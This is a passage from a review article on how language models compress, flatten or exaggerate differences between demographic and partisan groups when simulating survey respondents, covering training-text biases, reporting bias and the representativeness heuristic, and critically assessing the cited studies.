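Among attitudes, the models shrank differences by religion and ethnic origin the most. Black panel members were 20 points less likely than white ones to say that reducing economic inequality should not be a federal priority, but seven of the eleven main models put the two groups within 5 points of each other. The typical model showed no gap in attitudes between religious groups, while differences by income kept 71% of their size. A model might therefore give usable results for a study of class but misleading ones for a study of religion, even with the same questionnaire and the same people.

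### Policy choices in Chile, France and Brazil

A model can also compress, exaggerate and flatten differences in a single set of answers. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, used data from 1,991 Chilean, 843 French and 434 Brazilian adults who had chosen between pairs of policy proposals. They gave models from three freely downloadable families each person's age, sex and position on a left-right scale, then had the models make the same 20 choices as that person.

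The researchers then placed people and proposals on a two-dimensional map on which positions predict choices. They aligned the model's map with the human one by matching the proposals, and compared how widely the people were scattered. In the main comparisons, the variance of the synthetic people's positions was 0.4% to 10.5% of the human variance, so their standard deviation was roughly 6% to 32% of the human one. These figures cover the whole population, not each political camp. Some of the loss was unavoidable, because people with the same age, sex and political position had identical profiles.

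In Chile, Qwen3-32B reproduced about a quarter of the human spread but 59% of the distance between the average positions of left and right. The two camps became easier to tell apart, even though the gap between them narrowed, because positions within each camp converged even more. Software given the model's choices and basic demographic facts could tell left from right in 92.5% of test cases, compared with 67.4% for people's choices. But the model matched the choices of the individuals it was imitating only 52.3% of the time, barely better than chance.

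The political pattern also depended on a few words in the prompt. At first, the prompt gave each person's political position only as a number. In Chile, the differences between left and right on each proposal in the model's answers had a correlation of −0.44 with those among real people, so the model tended to give the left's preferences to the right and vice versa. When Fuentes-Jofre and Candia added a note that 1 meant extreme left and 10 extreme right, the correlation rose to 0.41 in Chile, from 0.49 to 0.83 in France, and from 0.41 to 0.77 in Brazil. They chose the model and the change after seeing the first results, so other models may respond differently.

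The synthetic public was still unrealistic with the clearer prompt. The left-right division over individual proposals was now 2.7 times as strong as among real people in Chile, 1.6 times in France and 1.4 times in Brazil. In Chile, the variance of the personas' positions fell further, from 6.2% to 1.6% of the human figure. Both changes probably have the same cause. If nearly every left-wing persona makes the same choice, a statistical model will estimate a very strong left-wing preference and very little variation among left-wing personas.

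### How models write about minorities and women

Earlier research often examined free text instead of survey answers. For *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) had GPT-3.5 write 52,000 stories, biographies and other texts of about 30 words each. The texts were about men and women from four American racial and ethnic groups. They converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and wording, then calculated how similar the texts about each group were to one another.

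GPT-3.5's texts about African, Asian and Hispanic Americans were more alike than its texts about white Americans, by 0.33, 0.31 and 0.18 standard deviations of the similarity score. The difference between women and men was only 0.04, and there was no gender difference among white Americans. Six other measures of similarity gave the same overall pattern. Naming a minority in the prompt may have drawn the model towards a few familiar themes. The two most similar stories about African American men both began "In a world divided by prejudice". Lee and colleagues did not compare the texts with human writing, so although their study shows that GPT-3.5 treated groups unequally, it does not measure how far the texts departed from the real variety within each group.

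*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) had already proposed a way to detect caricature in such texts. It measures individuation, which is whether software can distinguish what a model writes as a given persona from what it writes on the same topic as an unspecified person. It also measures exaggeration, which is whether the text resembles what the model writes about that type of person in general more than what it writes about the topic. For example, if a simulated Black woman discusses a recipe mainly in terms of being a Black woman, the text is a caricature. GPT-4's simulations of political and marginalised groups were especially prone to caricature, as were its simulations on general, uncontroversial topics. The exaggeration measure compares model texts with each other, so it is not evidence that the gaps between simulated groups are larger than those between real people.

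Later studies that compared models' answers with people's have confirmed the lack of variety. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) found that opinions within social groups varied much less in models' answers than among people. *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (2025) also found too little variety on climate questions, and the errors differed between combinations of traits. An average for all women or all Black Americans can hide such errors.

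The newer evidence on gender is less consistent. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) tested whether ten models attributed gender-stereotyped phrases to men or women. Two attributed masculine phrases to women more often than they attributed feminine phrases to men, and three did the opposite. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compared texts that models wrote under male and female versions of a prompt. The differences mostly followed gender stereotypes, and for short messages they were larger in GPT-5 than in the older GPT-4.1.

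Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *The Personality Trap*, reversed the usual procedure and had models invent people from answers to a personality questionnaire. When they changed the answers to give the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait linked to hostility and nonconformity, GPT-4o made 89% of the people non-binary, up from 29%. With GPT-3.5, the share stayed below 1%. All three gender experiments compare a model's outputs with one another, so they reveal stereotyped associations but can't show that a model exaggerates a gender gap. That requires a comparison with real men and women, like Ratto's.

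### When each error appears

Flattening is the most predictable error. It appears whenever a persona contains only a few traits and the real answers depend on much else. But a model's flattened answers can still show which groups are more varied. In Powdthavee's data, life satisfaction varies most among the poorest people, with a spread 45% above the average for all income groups. Claude Sonnet 5's average spread was much lower, but its spread for the poorest group was 58% above that average. A researcher could therefore learn from this model that life satisfaction varies more among poor people than among most others, but would greatly underestimate how many poor people are very unhappy or very happy.

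Exaggeration is most likely when the prompt names a trait that seems to imply the answer, the model gives one answer per person, and the groups' real percentages lie on either side of 50. The left-right labels in Chile meet the first two conditions. Results can differ when the labels are less closely related to the question. Da Silva and colleagues described people by country, age, sex, education, employment and marital status, without any political label, and found compression in every test on political ideology. They found exaggeration only for religious attendance and social trust, and even then the models rarely made the right groups differ.

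Compression is more likely when the label is only loosely connected to the answer, as with religion and views on inequality, or when one answer is the most common in every group. It is also more likely when researchers average a model's probabilities instead of collecting single answers, since a small difference in probability then stays small. Wang and colleagues used probabilities, which may be one reason they found much less exaggeration than Pew did. Small survey groups can make compression look worse than it is. da Silva and colleagues divided respondents from five countries and three survey waves into as many as 687 groups, many of which probably had only a few dozen members. Groups that small differ in a survey by chance alone, and a good model should not reproduce those differences.

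Models tend to reverse a difference between groups when a stereotype contradicts it. In the loneliness study by Li and colleagues, survey data showed that younger adults were lonelier than older adults in all four countries, contrary to the stereotype of lonely old age. Mistral Small 4 portrayed older adults as clearly lonelier in France, Italy and Poland, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so in Italy and Poland. Nearly all of the error came from the older group. Both models overestimated older adults' loneliness by 0.6 to 2.0 points in every country, while their averages for younger adults were within about half a point of the survey.

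## What in web text misrepresents groups?

Some of these errors probably start in the training text, before fine-tuning or a persona prompt has any effect. A small minority of people write most political posts, outsiders write much of the text that names a group, and writers generally leave out what seems ordinary. Researchers have better evidence for some of these imbalances than for their effects on models.

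### Who writes

*The Tip of the Iceberg* (Oswald, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) reports that studies across platforms and countries consistently find a few very active users producing most political content on social media, while most users only read. Slashdot's *Are a Few People Ruining the Internet For the Rest of Us?* cites research in which 10% of users produced roughly 97% of political tweets.

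Participation is uneven even in small groups that researchers set up for discussion. For *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* (2025), Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen recruited 520 Americans, divided them among six private Reddit communities and asked them to discuss 20 political issues over four weeks. Only 331 posted, and a handful wrote most of the 5,819 comments, according to Y94's *Study finds a small minority dominates online political debates* (2025). According to a summary from Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, the people who posted most tended to be men with a strong interest in politics.

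Frequent posters also have stronger partisan feelings. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2025) used two nationally representative election surveys in which people rated how warmly they felt towards each party. People whose two ratings were further apart posted about politics more often on Facebook and on Twitter, now X. Political posting fell between 2020 and 2024, but its link with partisan feeling grew stronger, particularly on X. Pew Research Center's *70% of U.S. social media users never or rarely post or share* found that only 9% of American social media users in 2020 said they often posted about political or social issues, and that moderates in both parties were more reluctant to do so. In a May 2025 poll (Morning Consult, 2025), independents were among the groups least likely to post daily on any subject, at 18%.

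How much this distorts a group's apparent opinion depends on whether its frequent posters think differently from its other members. If w is how often a person posts and x is that person's opinion, then

average opinion in posts = average opinion among people + Cov(w, x) / average of w

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if people with higher values of x post more. Suppose four fifths of a party's supporters are at 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the remaining fifth are at 6. Their average is 4.8. If the more extreme fifth post five times as often as the others, they write 56% of the posts, and the average opinion in the posts is 5.3. If the other party is a mirror image, its average moves from 3.2 to 2.7, so a gap of 1.6 among people becomes 2.7 in the text.

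In this example, the within-group spread also grows, from 0.60 to 0.75, because the extreme supporters are a small minority of the people but write about half of the posts. Unequal posting could therefore explain exaggeration, but it does not explain flattening well.

Törnberg measured feelings about the parties rather than positions on issues, and a person can detest the other party while holding moderate views on taxes. The posts may therefore misrepresent the parties' hostility more than their opinions. *Outgroup Animosity Has Risen for Politicians, Journalists, and a Sample of Partisan Users* (Fulay and Roy, 2023) analysed 67 million tweets and 30 million Reddit comments about political figures and organisations, and found that a small fraction of users wrote a disproportionate share of the hostile posts.

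The mix of authors also changes quickly. Törnberg estimated that in 2020, Democratic voters' share of Twitter posts was about 45 percentage points larger than Republican voters'. By 2024, Republicans had a modest lead. Two models trained on text from different years could therefore have learned from very different samples of each party.

However, much political text comes from authors outside the partisan minority that dominates users' own posts. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) found that news outlets produced 43.7% of the political posts in its data, and that over 80% of political content came from sources that were not explicitly political. Journalists have their own reasons for emphasising conflict, though. None of these studies tested whether a model trained on more representative authors would give more accurate answers about groups, so this explanation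 remains unproven.

### Who describes whom

People writing on the web rarely say which groups they belong to. A Black woman who writes about a mortgage or a football match usually has no reason to mention her race or sex, so nothing in the text connects her opinions with the words "Black woman". When those words do appear, the author may well be someone else writing about Black women. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) argued that a persona prompt that names a group will therefore tend to produce what outsiders think of the group, false beliefs included, instead of what its members think.

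The researchers tested this prediction with 3,200 participants and 16 identities defined by race, gender, race and gender combined, age or disability. Members of each group answered questions as themselves, and outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. In the summer of 2023, four models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two smaller, freely downloadable ones) answered the same questions when prompted to take on each identity. For each identity and question, they compared 100 answers from each source.

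The answers were free text, so the researchers compared them by meaning, much as Lee and colleagues did with GPT-3.5's stories. In the main comparison, they measured how far each model answer was from the nearest answer by a group member and from the nearest imitation by an outsider. They repeated the comparison with five other measures, two of which used answers reduced to a five-point scale.

The table shows the share of combinations of model, measure and question in which the model's answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations. It includes the identities for which the prediction held most often.

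| Identity | "What is it like to be [identity] in American society today?" | Two questions on political issues |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |
| Generation Z | not among the clearest cases | 27 of 48 |
| Woman | not among the clearest cases | 26 of 48 |

In one such imitation, GPT-4 wrote as a person with impaired vision and attributed that person's view of immigration partly to being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border.

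The predicted pattern was less consistent across the four models for the other 11 identities. It also did not appear when models and people judged whether messages were toxic or rewrote text more positively, because identity made little difference to anyone's answers on those tasks. The counts in the table are weaker evidence than they appear, since the six measures all use the same answers and are not independent tests.

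Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson suggested that the effect is strongest for groups that outsiders mention more often than members do. White Americans seldom mention their own race, and other people often discuss people who are non-binary or have impaired vision. This would explain which identities showed the strongest effect, but they proposed it after seeing the results and did not count who had written about each group in any training text.

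A second experiment came closer to testing the mechanism. Authors' names often accompany what they write, so a name should lead a model to text by members of a group rather than the text about them that a label leads it to. The researchers replaced labels such as "Black man" with distinctive names such as Darnell Pierre. On the questions about life in America and political issues, this often moved the answers for Black men and women part of the way toward those of real group members, except for Black men on one of the smaller models. Names helped less for White men and women.

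This result supports the explanation but has another possible cause. A name is a weaker hint than a label, so the model may write less about race. If real Black participants also say little about race when they discuss healthcare, the model's answers will become more similar to theirs even if it has learned nothing from Black authors. An experiment could distinguish between these causes by giving the model a label but telling it not to mention the identity.

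Even where the prediction held, the study shows only whose answers the models resembled. Outsiders might exaggerate how much a group differs from others, or they might assume that everyone thinks as they do, so a model that resembles them could make the gap between groups too large or too small. Determining which would require a separate comparison of averages.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson also found that all four models flattened groups, giving less varied answers than people in the same group on nearly every measure. In 100 answers, the GPT models typically used only three of the five points on the scale. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, did not solve the problem. GPT-4 matched people only in its variety of words, and only at a temperature where its answers no longer made sense.

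The researchers attributed this lack of variety to cross-entropy, the quantity that training minimises, because it rewards likely text. That explanation is doubtful. If a share p of authors continue a sentence with "support" and the rest with "oppose", a model that gives "support" the probability q has an average loss of

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

The expected loss is smallest when q, the probability the model gives an answer, equals p, that answer's share in the training data. With p = 0.6, a model that gives the answer 60% has a loss of 0.67, while one that gives it 99% has a loss of 1.85. Training therefore penalises a model for making a divided group look unanimous. All four models had been trained further as assistants, and reduced variety from that fine-tuning is a more likely cause of the apparent unanimity.

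### What gets written down

Even if a representative sample of people wrote the web, they would not mention things as often as they happen. This mismatch is called reporting bias. For example, people report a quarrel at a school meeting, but not the many meetings without one.

The effect on a group gap can go either way. Suppose writers mention a person who has some trait k times as often as a person who lacks it. Then

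odds of the trait in text = k × odds of the trait among people

where the odds are p / (1 − p) for a share p. The table applies this to two invented pairs of groups with k = 10.

| Shares among people | Real gap | Shares in text | Gap in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 1% | 4 points | 34% and 9% | 25 points |
| 70% and 50% | 20 points | 96% and 91% | 5 points |

Although writers treat both groups the same way here, the gap grows sixfold when the trait is rare and shrinks to a quarter of its size when the trait is common. Reporting bias could therefore both exaggerate and compress differences between groups, even without prejudice against either. If writers also notice the trait more in one group than in the other, they can create a gap where none exists.

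This calculation is only an argument about what could happen, but there is evidence that people mention traits unevenly. *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models* (Nicolas and Caliskan, 2024) describes earlier research in which Americans rated nurses and doctors as similarly warm and similarly competent, but mostly mentioned warmth for nurses and competence for doctors when listing characteristics in their own words. Ordinary writing resembles the lists more than the ratings, so someone who learned about the two professions from text might conclude that doctors are less warm than nurses.

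ChatGPT's own lists showed the same pattern. The warmth-related characteristics it gave for Christians and Hindus were about equally favourable, but warmth came up far more often for Christians. Across all the groups in the study, how warm a group seemed accounted for only about 5% of the variation in how often warmth came up. Nicolas and Caliskan examined the model's output, not its training text, so they did not show that reporting bias caused the pattern.

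Web content can also misrepresent the make-up of a group. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, studied age because it can be checked against official statistics. In the American workforce, the age distributions of women and men have not clearly differed since 2009. But women looked younger than men across nearly 1.4 million online images and videos from sources including Google, Wikipedia and YouTube. In images from the film database IMDb of celebrities whose true ages were known, women were on average 6.5 years younger than men.

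The researchers matched Google images for 867 occupations with the census. They had to compare whole industries, since the census does not publish ages by both sex and occupation. In sales and management, the images showed a larger age gap than the census did in any year. In production and in services, women were older than men in every census year, but the images showed men as older.

Text showed a similar association. Guilbeault and colleagues used the internal representations of GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, to place 3,495 social categories on one scale from female to male and another from young to old. Categories placed closer to male were also placed closer to old, with a correlation of 0.87, and eight other language models showed the same pattern. A correlation this strong is unlikely to reflect the workforce, because in the census, occupations with more women do not have a lower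 median age. Some of the association could still be accurate, since a chairman of the board is usually older than an intern and often a man.

The association also affected a chatbot's output. GPT-4o mini wrote 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations under female and male names chosen to suggest similar ages. On average, the women in these résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men and had 0.9 years less experience. The workforce as a whole has almost no age gap between women and men, so this difference looks more invented than exaggerated.

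Guilbeault and colleagues did not settle on a cause. The entertainment industry's preference for young women probably explains the celebrity images, but not the association in text from many other sources. They also noted that Reddit users and Wikipedia editors are disproportionately male. The distortion could therefore come from who writes as much as from what writers choose to mention, and this comparison with the census cannot separate the two.

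### Changing the training text

To show that text causes a model's bias, researchers have to change the text and see whether the bias changes. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) did this for a simple form of "us versus them" thinking in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*. They first had 77 models each write 2,000 sentences beginning with "We are" or "They are". Other software classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative.

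Of the 56 models that could simply continue the two words, 52 wrote positive sentences more often about "us", and 50 wrote negative ones more often about "them". Across these models, the odds that a sentence was positive were 93% higher for "we" than for "they", and the odds that it was negative were 115% higher for "they". (Odds differ from probabilities, so if 30% of the "they" sentences were positive, 93% higher odds would mean that about 45% of the "we" sentences were.) *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (2026) found similar differences in Chinese models.

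Human web text contains the same bias. Hu and colleagues took sentences with the same openings from four large collections of the kind developers use for training, which include text from news sites, Wikipedia, Reddit and many other sources. Sentences about "us" had 68% higher odds of being positive than sentences about "them", and sentences about "them" had 70% higher odds of being negative. Favouritism towards "us" was statistically indistinguishable from the human average in 44 of the 56 models, and hostility towards "them" was in 42. This similarity suggests that the models learned the bias from web text, and Savcisens (2025) also called this likely in a commentary, *Large language models act as if they are part of a group*. The similarity does not prove it, however, and the figures for all 56 models combined were somewhat higher than those for the human text.

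The researchers then fine-tuned 12 small and medium-sized models on tweets by American Republicans or Democrats. This was further training on raw text, with no instructions or human ratings. Both biases rose in every model:

| Odds compared with the other kind of sentence | Before | After partisan tweets |
|---|---|---|
| "We" sentence is positive | 86% higher | 361% higher |
| "They" sentence is negative | 83% higher | 550% higher |

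In the most direct test, Hu and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with the smallest version of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) after removing half or all of the tweets' positive sentences about "us", negative sentences about "them", or both. Removing all of both kinds reduced the two biases to about the original model's level or lower, and nearly eliminated favouritism towards "us". The effect of the same partisans' tweets therefore depended heavily on which sentences remained.

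Removing half of the sentences reduced the bias much less, leaving it close to its level with the full data. If the model had simply copied frequencies, removing half of the positive "we" sentences should have roughly halved the odds of producing one. One program selected the sentences for removal and another judged the results, so some hostile or self-congratulatory sentences may have remained in the data. The model may also have picked up the partisan tone from the rest of the tweets. Either way, a developer could not count on partial filtering to reduce bias proportionally.

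These experiments are good evidence that training text can cause bias, at least when it is the last text a model is trained on. They are weaker evidence about pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training. Hu and colleagues used fine-tuning as a substitute because training a set of models from scratch was too expensive. Partisan tweets concentrated at the end of training may have a much stronger effect than the same tweets scattered through a huge and varied collection. The removal test also used a model with less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, and larger models may respond differently.

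The researchers also measured an outcome that is only loosely related to the gap between groups. "They" in these sentences can be anyone, and a model could write hostile sentences about the other side while estimating both parties' views on abortion correctly. The researchers did not compare the partisans' tweets with tweets by less political people, so they did not isolate the effect of who writes the text. That would take at least two models trained from scratch on the same collection of text, one with every post included and one with some of the most prolific authors' posts removed. Researchers could then ask both models the same survey questions and compare their party gaps with those among real voters.

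## Do models stereotype in the way people do?

People also misjudge how groups differ, and some of their errors resemble language models' errors. One explanation for people's errors is that they judge a group by whatever sets it apart from other groups. Several researchers have asked whether models do something similar.

### Judging a group by what sets it apart

Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, turned this explanation into a mathematical theory, based on what the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called the representativeness heuristic. A trait is representative of a group if it is much more common there than in a comparison group. Representativeness is the ratio

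R = P(trait | group) / P(trait | comparison group)

where P(trait | group) is the share of the group that has the trait. About 10% of Irish people have red hair, compared with less than 2% of people worldwide. If the worldwide share is 2%, R is 5 for red hair and 0.90/0.98, or 0.92, for all other colours combined. Red hair is therefore the most representative hair colour of the Irish, although nine in ten of them don't have it. According to the theory, redheads come to mind first when people think of the Irish, so people overestimate how many there are. One version of the theory gives

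believed share = true share × R^θ / (sum of true share × R^θ over all traits)

where θ is the strength of the heuristic. With θ = 0, the belief is correct. With θ = 1, the believed share of redheads is 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.83), or 38%.

For answers on a numbered scale, Bordalo and colleagues derived a simpler formula, which is an approximation for groups with similar distributions:

believed average = (1 + γ) × own group's average − γ × other group's average

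The two groups in the earlier worked example have averages of 4.8 and 3.2. If γ is 0.5, the believed averages are 1.5 × 4.8 − 0.5 × 3.2 = 5.6 and 1.5 × 3.2 − 0.5 × 4.8 = 2.4. The gap grows by a factor of 1 + 2γ, which here doubles it from 1.6 to 3.2. The belief exaggerates the difference, but it has a "kernel of truth" because the difference is real and the belief gets its direction right.

The formula implies that beliefs about a group depend on which other group people compare it with. Bordalo and colleagues tested this with pictures of 25 cartoon girls, 13 in purple T-shirts and 12 in green. Some participants saw the girls next to boys with the same mix of colours. Others saw them next to boys who wore blue instead of green, which made green representative of the girls. Participants viewed the pictures for 15 seconds and then answered a few unrelated questions. When asked about the girls'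 shirts, 35% of those who had seen boys in green wrongly thought green was the more common colour, compared with 46% of those who had seen boys in blue. Results varied across the other experiments of this kind, but the pooled data showed the same effect.

Bordalo and colleagues also compared Americans' political positions with people's beliefs about them, using 45 moral questions and ten questions from the American National Election Studies, each asked in several years. In 109 of 111 comparisons, people overestimated the gap between liberals and conservatives, by an average of 0.62 points on six- and seven-point scales. The formula predicted the direction of these errors better than their size. It requires the weight on a group's own average to be 1 + γ and the weight on the other group's average to be −γ. For beliefs about conservatives in the election data, the estimated weights were 0.98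 and −0.86, which imply conflicting values of γ, about zero and 0.86.

### What Americans get wrong about the parties

Ahler and Sood (2017), in *The Parties in our Heads*, asked 1,000 Americans in March 2015 what share of each party's supporters belonged to certain groups.

| Party supporters | Actual share | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats: Black | 23.9% | 41.9% |
| Democrats: union members | 10.5% | 39.3% |
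| Democrats: gay, lesbian or bisexual | 6.3% | 31.7% |
| Democrats: atheist or agnostic | 8.7% | 28.7% |
| Republicans: earn over $250,000 | 2.2% | 38.2% |
| Republicans: evangelical | 34.3% | 41.6% |
| Republicans: Southern | 35.7% | 40.4% |
| Republicans: 65 or older | 21.3% | 39.1% |

People made larger errors about the opposing party. Republicans overestimated the shares of the four Democratic groups by an average of 306%, while Democrats overestimated them by 214%. In another experiment, with just under 100 people per condition, neither paying people for accurate answers nor showing them each group's share of the American population reduced the errors. Requiring the shares to add up to 100% reduced the average error only from 23.1 to about 21 points. Representativeness may not explain all of the error, because people also overestimated most of these groups' shares of the whole population,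 though by less.

For most of the groups, the people who followed political news most closely made the largest errors. If they also write much of the political text on the web, models may learn these misperceptions directly from them.

Later surveys found that people also misjudge others' opinions. In *Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance* (2025), Democrats and Republicans overestimated the other party's support for political violence and undemocratic practices on every question. According to Annenberg School for Communication's *New Study Reveals Democrats and Republicans Vastly Underestimate the Diversity*, partisans' greater error was underestimating the variety of views within the parties.

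### How six models placed the parties

In *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025) used ten questions from the election studies, on subjects such as health insurance, defence spending and abortion. Voters had placed themselves on each scale and guessed where the two parties stood. The researchers asked six models to place the parties on the same scales, repeating each question 20 times, and compared the models' answers with both sets of voter answers.

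The table averages their published results for the nine questions with seven-point scales, where higher numbers are more conservative. It includes two of the models.

| Placement | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters' own positions | 4.5 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| People's guesses about the parties | 4.6 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.9 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.1 | 2.4 | 3.7 |

People overestimated the gap between voters by about a third. Llama 2 nearly doubled the actual gap, and GPT-3.5 more than tripled it. On health insurance, for example, Republican voters averaged 4.9, people guessed 5.1, and GPT-3.5 answered 6.9.

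Jeoung and colleagues also estimated γ for each model. They added a second data set, which contained answers from 266 Republicans and 450 Democrats to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. The questionnaire asks how much people care about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The data set did not include guesses about the parties.

| | γ, election questions | γ without the question on women's role | γ, moral questionnaire |
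|---|---|---|---|
| People's guesses | 0.44 | 0.13 | |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.66 | 1.53 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Gemini Pro | 1.66 | 1.61 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 | not reported | −0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | not reported | 0.90 |

The middle column shows how much the averages depend on a single question. Jeoung and colleagues calculated γ from the Republican placements alone by dividing the error by the real gap between the parties. On whether women should have an equal role in society, that gap was only 0.27 points, so a modest error produced a γ of 3.26 for people. Without this question, people's guesses about Republicans were almost right on average, but all four models with published details still exaggerated.

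However, the election data are a questionable benchmark for these models. Jeoung and colleagues used 39,725 partisans' answers to one question, far more than a single election study collects, so the averages must combine many years. Bordalo and colleagues date the question on women's role to 1972–1998, but the models' prompts gave no year. If party voters have moved apart since then, a model that describes today's voters correctly will seem to exaggerate their differences. People's guesses don't have this problem because they come from the same surveys as the voters' answers, so the comparison would be biased against the models by an unknown amount.

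### Warning a model about the heuristic

People can sometimes correct a judgement once they know they relied on a heuristic. Jeoung and colleagues tested whether the same is true of models. In one prompt, they explained the representativeness heuristic before asking the question. In another they asked for reasons, and in a third they showed the model its first answer with the explanation and asked for a revision.

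To judge the effect, they took the answer that was most representative of Republicans in the model's output and calculated

κ = [P(answer | Republicans) / P(answer | Democrats), in the model] / P(answer | Republicans), among people

A high κ means the model strongly associates Republicans with an answer that few of them give. On the election questions, GPT-4's average κ fell from 115 to 27 with the warning, 33 with reasons and 25 after revision. All three prompts also lowered κ for GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Gemini. The warning hardly changed Qwen2.5's κ of 11 and raised Llama 3's from 11 to 17. Jeoung and colleagues concluded that the prompts can partly reduce stereotyping.

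The published numbers suggest that much of the improvement came from using fewer runs. To avoid dividing by zero, the researchers added one to the count of each answer. Suppose a model places Republicans at 6 in all 20 runs and never places Democrats there. The ratio is then (20 + 1) / (0 + 1) = 21. On the liberal-conservative scale, 37% of Republicans chose 6, so κ is 21/0.37, or about 57. With five runs, equally unanimous answers give a ratio of 6 and a κ of about 16. GPT-4's published values on this scale were 56.65 without the warning and 16.18 with it. On three other questions, its κ also fell by a factor of 3.5, which is 21/6.

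Fewer runs with the warning would produce this pattern even if the model's answers did not change. That there were fewer runs is an inference from the results, since Jeoung and colleagues describe 20 runs for their analysis. But κ would be a poor guide to exaggeration regardless of the number of runs. A model that always places Republicans at 5 and Democrats at 4 has a high κ, although its gap of one point is smaller than the real gap of 1.65. To show that a warning helps, researchers would have to report the gap with and without it, using the same number of runs.

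### Placing a party or its voters

The correct position for a party may differ from the average position of its voters, because its platform, leaders and voting record in Congress can be further from the centre. In the illustration in Jeoung and colleagues' paper, models place "the Democratic Party", but the listed prompts use "Democrats", which could mean either the politicians or the voters. GPT-3.5's answer of 6.9 on health insurance might be a fair description of Republican politicians but a bad one of Republican voters.

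Bordalo and colleagues also used party placements as a substitute for beliefs about voters. Their moral questions asked about a "typical liberal" or "typical conservative" instead, and people exaggerated about as much (0.66 points, compared with 0.59 in the election data). So the wording probably explains only part of people's exaggeration. Ahler and Sood also found little sign that people were thinking of politicians when they estimated each party's make-up.

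*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) avoided this ambiguity by prompting GPT-4o to answer as a typical member of each party. On six questions about environmentally friendly consumption, answered on a scale from 1 to 5, real Republicans averaged 3.73 and real Democrats 4.15. The simulated Republicans and Democrats averaged 3.08 and 4.58, so the gap grew from 0.42 to 1.49. The model therefore exaggerated the difference even when it was asked to answer as a party member and not about the party as an organisation.

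The comparison with people was less clear, because the model was more accurate than people about Republicans but less accurate about Democrats. Democrats' guesses about Republicans were off by 1.49 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 for the Republican chatbot. Republicans' guesses about Democrats were off by 0.24, compared with 0.56 for the Democratic chatbot. This test was easier for a model than Jeoung and colleagues' test, because it used only people's guesses about their opponents, which tend to be worse than their guesses about their own party.

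After ten minutes of conversation with a chatbot representing the other party, participants' beliefs about that party became more accurate, especially among Democrats. An exaggerated picture of a party can still make a person's beliefs more accurate if those beliefs were even further from the truth.

The six models that Jeoung and colleagues tested all date from 2024 or earlier. Later studies are not direct replications, because Shor and colleagues and Chen and colleagues compared models with survey answers, not with people's guesses about groups. There is good evidence that newer models still rely too much on group labels, but the evidence that models exaggerate more than people do is older and mixed.

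### Similar errors, different causes?

Even a reliable γ above zero would not show that models use the representativeness heuristic. The theory assumes that a person has the correct distribution in memory and distorts it when recalling it, but a model may never have learned the correct distribution. It could learn an exaggerated gap between groups from frequent posters, or from writers who are stereotyping, and then reproduce that gap without distorting it further. A model can also widen a gap by always choosing a group's most common answer.

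Defence spending is a useful test because the most common answer among Republicans was 4, while the most representative was 6. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini placed Republicans between 6.0 and 6.7, and Llama 2 placed them at 5. Choosing the most common answer cannot explain these placements. Representativeness can, but so can exaggerated training text or an accurate description of the party's politicians.

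Across questions, the fit is poor. The formula multiplies every gap by the same factor, so a gap of zero should stay zero. A straight line fitted to the nine seven-point questions gives

GPT-3.5's gap = 2.0 + 1.5 × voters' gap

For people's guesses, the equivalent line is 0.4 + 1.0 × voters' gap. GPT-3.5 therefore answered as if the parties differed widely on any political question, even those on which voters barely differed. People did this too, but much less. Nine questions are too few for precise estimates, and some of the extra two points may come from the age of the survey data. Jeoung and colleagues also reported a separate measure of how much representativeness affects the answers, calculated by dividing the model's error by a measure of representativeness. Where the most conservative answers are more common among Republicans, the result is positive whenever the model exaggerates,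 so it can't show whether representativeness is the cause.

A version of the T-shirt experiment would be more informative. With γ = 0.5, people who compare Republicans at 4.8 with Democrats at 3.2 should place Republicans at 5.6, while people who compare Republicans with a more conservative group at 6.0 should place Republicans at 4.2. Researchers could ask a model about Republicans alongside each group. If its placement of Republicans did not change, representativeness would be an unlikely explanation. Jeoung and colleagues compared only Republicans and Democrats.

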